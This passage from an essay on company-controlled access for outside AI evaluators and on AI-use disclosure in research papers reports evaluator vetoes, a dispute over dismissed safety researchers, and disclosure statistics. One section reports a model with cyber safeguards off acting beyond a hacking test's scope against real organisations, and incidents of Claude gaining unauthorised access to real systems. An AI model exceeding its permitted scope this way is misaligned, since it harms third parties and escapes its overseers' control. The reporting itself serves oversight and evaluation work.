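Both reviews criticised the company anyway. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

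The October veto could have done harm even though Anthropic didn't use it, because readers only ever see the reviews that a company did not veto. The reviewers also knew about the veto while they were writing, and even they might not be able to say whether it affected their choice of words. The November terms are much better because they let readers know that information is missing. Readers still have to trust METR's description of what was left out, but METR is not the company with a reason to hide it.

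Unlike readers of most of those drug trials, METR's readers learn about the company's rights before they reach the findings.

### What happens to employees who talk to evaluators

Outside evaluators also depend on company staff willing to explain things to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

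The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company is entitled to keep some secrets, even from an evaluator it has invited in. But OpenAI's employees can't tell from the public accounts what they may share, so the safest response is to share less with METR than they are allowed to. That could weaken an evaluation even if OpenAI was justified in dismissing the researchers. Companies could reduce this problem by giving both staff and the evaluator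 a written list of what staff may discuss with the evaluator.

### What restricted access has revealed

The main defence of all these arrangements is that they produce knowledge nobody could get otherwise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a recent example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but in nine of the 43 runs it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

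The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October. A member of the public could not have run the same test on Fable 5, the generally released model, because it has those safeguards. So it seems very likely that the public learned something important about the tested model through the special access, and that the findings were unwelcome to Anthropic.

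Preparing to share information with an outside group can help even before the group examines it. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While putting together transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

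I find this defence convincing as a reason to accept restricted access, but people often use it to justify whatever restrictions come with that access. The institute needed a model without safeguards, but it did not need to give Anthropic a veto over its report, nor did Højmark's team need secrecy about who trained the models. A company can have good reasons to keep a dangerous capability or a customer's data confidential. It is much harder to think of a good reason not to tell readers that the company withheld something.

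### Proposals for better terms

In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen proposed that policymakers set up an independent body to run access programmes, so that a proposal's chances would not depend on whether the company likes it. Companies would no longer choose the researchers or their projects. This would also remove much of the fear of criticising a company, since it could not quietly drop someone from next year's list. Companies would have to agree to the change or governments would have to force them, and neither seemed close at the time.

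The Advisory Group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted in September is unpaid and independent, and Hairer says its members are free to ask anyone for advice. Independence is easier for them than for METR, because advising a company on how to publish theorems doesn't require seeing the inside of its model.

The report from the mathematicians' summit at Harvard in October calls for sustained partnerships between universities, industry and government, guided by the mathematical community. One of the summit's five working groups discussed collaboration between universities and AI companies. Harvard CMSA recommends that departments create "a more porous boundary" between universities and other sectors, with flexible leave, joint appointments and internships that make it easier for staff and students to move back and forth. It also wants mathematicians to keep opportunities to contribute without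 using AI tools.

The Harvard proposals have considerable merit. Someone who has spent a year at OpenAI knows which questions to ask and can often tell when an answer is incomplete. Students also need jobs, and many of those jobs will be at AI companies. But a joint appointment is a much stronger tie than a free subscription, and a doctoral student who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason not to write that Claude's proofs are badly attributed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties in social media research came mostly from a fairly small group of scientists who had long-lasting relationships with companies. The Harvard proposals would create more such relationships in mathematics.

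The idea that the community should guide these partnerships is important because individual researchers have almost no bargaining power. Anthropic will not rewrite its rules for one applicant who dislikes the publicity clause, but it might if thirty mathematics departments all refused to send interns without a right to publish. The departments could ask for the terms METR got in November, which allow the company to remove its secrets and the researcher to disclose that it has done so.

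## Do authors disclose, and what should a disclosure contain?

Terms that let researchers disclose a company's involvement help readers only if researchers disclose it. Most of the evidence is about the simpler question of whether authors say they used AI at all, and many don't.

### What mathematicians disclose

De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes a count that he did by hand. De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory that appeared on the preprint server arXiv from 14 to 18 September 2026. There were 152 papers by about 300 authors:

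- 85 (56%) had no statement about AI;
- 53 (35%) reported using AI for the mathematics;
- 8 (5%) reported using it only for things like language, typesetting or figures;
- 6 (4%) said that the authors had used no AI.

It is hard to tell how common AI use is because some papers don't disclose whether AI was used. The overall share that used it for the mathematics is 35% if none of these papers did, and 91% if all of them did. De Bie's request that authors who used no AI say so is therefore sensible.

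He also wrote to every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or suggesting improvements to the one they had. By mid-October he had received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their paper, so some of them had probably not thought of it before. But some people refused to name the exact model they used.

### What computer scientists expect and what they write

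Computer scientists disclose AI use more often, but many of their statements aren't very informative. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found that 35 of 65 leading conferences had a disclosure policy. Most of these policies borrowed from one of four professional societies, none of which specified which details a statement should contain.

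Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI's help with each of 21 tasks, from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, and finding relevant literature 2.46. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when the author did most of it and checked the AI closely.

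Finally, they collected 13,867 statements from two conferences. At EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, 40% of accepted papers had a statement. At ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, 64% of submissions had one. Nearly all the ICLR statements (96.5%) mentioned editing, which the people surveyed thought hardly needed disclosing, and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Far more people ask a chatbot to fix their English than to generate a dataset, so these figures don't prove that authors hid the important uses.

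In the survey, 71% wanted authors to take responsibility for the AI's work, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones accepted it. Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained the same three-paragraph statement, word for word. The papers had no authors in common, contrary to what Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected, and an AI detector flagged the statement as AI-generated.

In 2026 ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, but the rule didn't list particular tasks. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* makes a section on AI mandatory and lists the tasks that authors must report, such as proposing hypotheses, helping with proofs and interpreting results. The list seems to have led to fuller disclosure. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 of the new statements. Sixty-one reported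 only help with tasks such as language, literature searches and figures. Another 37 added help with code, 37 added help with the research itself, and 24 said that AI had done research work largely on its own. Researchers may also have been using AI for more tasks by then, so the new rule doesn't explain all of the change.

### The gap between use and disclosure

Disclosure is much rarer in journals. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The share had risen to only 0.43% by early 2025. They estimated from statistical patterns in the wording that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. AI use also grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one.

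The ratio of 40 to one probably exaggerates how often authors break the rules. He and Bu's method can't distinguish an author who had AI write a section from one who had it polish the English, and some journals don't require authors to disclose polishing. They also looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, so they may have missed some in the separate declaration that Elsevier asks for.

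More recent counts are higher. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, estimated that 3.7% of engineering articles published in 2025 disclosed AI help with the writing. One publisher accounted for four in five of these disclosures, which suggests that a publisher's procedures strongly affect how often authors disclose. Cokyasar also cites a Wiley survey from August 2025 in which 84% of researchers said they used AI in their work. The gap seems too large to be explained by researchers who use AI at work but didn't use it on a particular paper.

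The figures from medicine are similar. *Lexical Diffusion* found disclosures in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) in an ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026, and *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found them in 51 of 2,046 (2.5%). According to *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 11.2% of publications in *JAMA Network Open* by March 2025, but only a small number disclosed AI use. The detector is not very reliable. Before chatbots became popular, it flagged up to 2.2% of papers in a month, and it caught only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used AI.

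The conferences probably did better because they asked authors directly. EMNLP, for example, asks about AI in its submission checklist. Springer has told the editors of a journal where De Bie is on the board that it will require AI statements for new submissions by the end of 2026.

### Why authors stay silent

Authors often can't tell whether they need to disclose anything. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure if AI helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not if it only checked grammar and spelling. If an author asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph, the chatbot may also change its emphasis, and it is unclear which rule then applies.

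Mirończuk describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini that would require disclosure only when AI produces evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions or directly shapes the text. Disclosing the use of AI for editing or brainstorming would be optional. This rule is easier to apply, but an author may not realise while brainstorming that one of the model's suggestions will become the paper's main idea.

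Disclosure also takes effort and depends on memory, which is unreliable. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did creative tasks alone, with AI, or partly with it. A week later, they often misremembered whether an idea or sentence was theirs or the AI's, especially if they had used AI for only part of the work. Even an honest author who writes the statement on the day of submission may therefore leave things out, and keeping the chat logs would help.

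Authors also worry about what others will think. Matsubara suggests that they may fear a lower score if they disclose AI use, but also fear criticism for not using AI if their English is awkward. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that disclosing help with translation can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker, and suggest hiding that part of the statement from reviewers. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) argues that disclosure is risky because reviewers have no agreed way to interpret it, so some may take it as a sign of less effort or originality. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) says that the outcome to avoid "at all costs" is authors concealing their AI use to escape criticism from their peers.

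Researchers who depend on a company may also not disclose the arrangement because they have promised to keep it secret, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath.

### Does disclosure lower trust?

These worries have some basis. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. Mirończuk describes another experiment, from 2023, in which 402 Americans judged researchers who delegated part of their work to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants had less trust in the researchers who used the model and expected their results to be less accurate. But the participants were not scientists, and they weren't told whether the researcher had checked the output. They may also have been right about the accuracy, given the models available in 2023.

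*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 69 readers with a background in machine learning. The readers saw abstracts in three versions: the original, one a language model had edited, and one it had written from the rest of the paper. Some readers knew which version they were reading. The others had to guess and did no better than chance, correctly identifying only three of 33 AI-written abstracts. The table shows the average trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2.

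| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in the AI-written abstracts, but the rating for those hardly changed. They base this conclusion on 0.54 being significantly above zero when 0.51 was not, which doesn't show that the two ratings differ. The guessers are also an odd comparison group, because the researchers had asked them to look for signs of AI. Ordinary readers might be less suspicious of an abstract with no label.

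AI systems now read some submissions too. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changed only the statement about AI, and had six AI reviewers rate the different versions out of 10. They compared each rating with the one the same paper got when it said that the authors had used no AI:

- **Help with writing, code or research:** no reviewer gave significantly lower ratings.
- **An AI agent planned and ran the experiments, and the authors reviewed each step:** three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings, by about 0.1 to 0.5 points.
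- **AI did everything:** all six gave lower ratings, by 0.2 to 4.1 points.

Even a small drop in rating can matter at a competitive conference. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4% of papers and only one paper discloses an agent. Where the drop in rating was significant, disclosure typically added 8 to 18 percentage points to the rejection rate of papers the reviewer would otherwise have accepted.

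So authors who used AI to improve their English seem to have little to fear from these reviewers, but authors who relied on an agent have a reason to understate what it did, which unfortunately is what readers most need to know. Leysen and colleagues suggest not showing the statement to AI reviewers. They know of no experiment that tests whether the statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. Hiding it from human reviewers would be harder to justify, because reviewers who know that an agent ran the experiments know to check the code carefully. A journal could ask reviewers for a first rating before showing them the statement.

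### What the proposed forms ask for

A standard form saves authors from inventing their own wording. Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed one, DAISY, that turns authors' answers about how they used AI into a statement. In a test with 31 authors, the DAISY statements were more complete than the ones authors wrote unaided, and about a sentence longer (127 characters on average). The authors were no less comfortable with the DAISY statements, and preferred a version they could edit.

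As Mirończuk describes it, GAIDeT classifies the tasks authors delegate to AI and indicates how much human oversight each needs. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) propose that authors report AI's role at each stage of the work: formulating the problem, finding the solution, verifying it and explaining it. This suits mathematics well, because it would make clear when a person posed a question and a model answered it.

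*Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Model Influence Statement, a voluntary addition to a paper that covers the model itself in more detail. Authors give the model's name, developer, version and licence, say what they know about its training data, and describe what it did. They can also include important prompts. They may answer "unknown" to any question, because requiring information they can't get would encourage them to leave blanks or make something up.

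This is a good idea for anyone using a public closed model. It works less well if an author works for the provider, because that author may know the answer but not be allowed to give it. The form should have a separate answer for information the provider has withheld.

*Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025) labels which passages a human wrote and which an AI wrote. Readers can see GPT-5's proof almost exactly as the model produced it, and follow links to many of the conversations behind the paper. But the labels don't show who had the ideas. Schmitt wrote one of the later proofs himself, so it has a human label, although its main step uses the same inequality as GPT-5's earlier proof. Readers can work this out only because he also explains how he got the result.

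These forms cover access conditions in much less detail. DAISY, GAIDeT and ICLR's list concentrate on how authors used AI. The Model Influence Statement has a field for the licence, but none for free credits or the provider's right to review a draft. Schmitt's recommendations don't mention access either, but in his own paper he lists the subscriptions he used, at $100 a month for Claude and $20 each for ChatGPT and Google's AI, and reports a gift from Google to the project that tested his problem on AI models. De Bie is the most direct and says that authors should always disclose financial support from AI companies and priority access to those companies' models.

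### A worked example

Suppose two academics, Weber and Costa, want to prove a conjecture about networks. A company lets them use an unreleased model and gives them credits worth $5,000. They write the prompts, and Lind, an engineer at the company, runs the model 40 times and sends them the replies. Three of the replies contain a correct proof, which Weber and Costa check and rewrite. The company has 30 days to read the draft and asks them to remove a sentence about how much computing the model used. In the paper, they claim that the conjecture is true and that the model proved it in three of 40 attempts.

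Weber and Costa are clearly authors, and the model and the company are not. Lind is a harder case because running the model is not much of a contribution to the theorem, but only she can confirm that there were 40 attempts rather than 400, and someone has to be accountable for that number. ICMJE counts a substantial contribution to acquiring data towards authorship, so Weber and Costa should invite Lind to help revise the paper, approve it and share responsibility for it. If they were claiming only the theorem, thanking her would be enough.

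| Part of the paper | What belongs there | Where existing rules are silent or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Author line | Weber, Costa and Lind, with the company as Lind's affiliation | COPE excludes AI tools but doesn't say whether a company can be an author |
| Contribution statement | Weber and Costa chose the problem, wrote the prompts, checked the proof and wrote the draft; Lind ran the model and collected the replies; all three revised the paper | CRediT has no category for what the model did |
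| Acknowledgements | Thanks to the company for the model and credits, and to colleagues who helped | Thanking a company doesn't tell readers what it got in return |
| Methods | The model's internal name and version, the dates, settings and prompts; the 40 attempts and three successes; that the model supplied the proof, and how the authors checked it; that readers can't use the model | The main rules on AI ask for the tool and its purpose, but not for failed attempts or whether others can use the model |
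| Competing interests | The credits, the early access, Lind's job and any shares, the company's right to read the draft, and what it removed | The rules on AI don't cover these; general rules on sponsors might, if a company that lends a model counts as a sponsor |
| Data availability | A link to a permanent archive with the prompts and all 40 replies; a statement that the model is not available | The rules on AI don't say what authors should do if they can't share the model |

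The competing interests statement could read:

> The company gave Weber and Costa early access to the model and credits worth $5,000. Lind works for the company and owns shares in it. The company could read the draft for 30 days but could not prevent publication. At its request, we removed a sentence about how much computing the model used. It asked for no other changes.

The last two sentences are the most useful, because they tell readers what is missing and that the company didn't ask for anything else to be removed. The authors should be equally precise about the training data. If Lind knows that the data included papers on the conjecture but can't say so, writing "unknown" would be false. The paper should instead say that the company did not allow the authors to describe the data.

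Journals want the information about AI in different places, and some, such as *Science*, ask for it in the cover letter as well as the paper, according to Van-Lane and colleagues. Authors can follow whichever rule applies, as long as everything is also in the published paper, since readers don't see the cover letter.

Weber and Costa should get the company to agree to these disclosures before Lind first runs the model. They will have much less bargaining power once the company has a proof they haven't seen.
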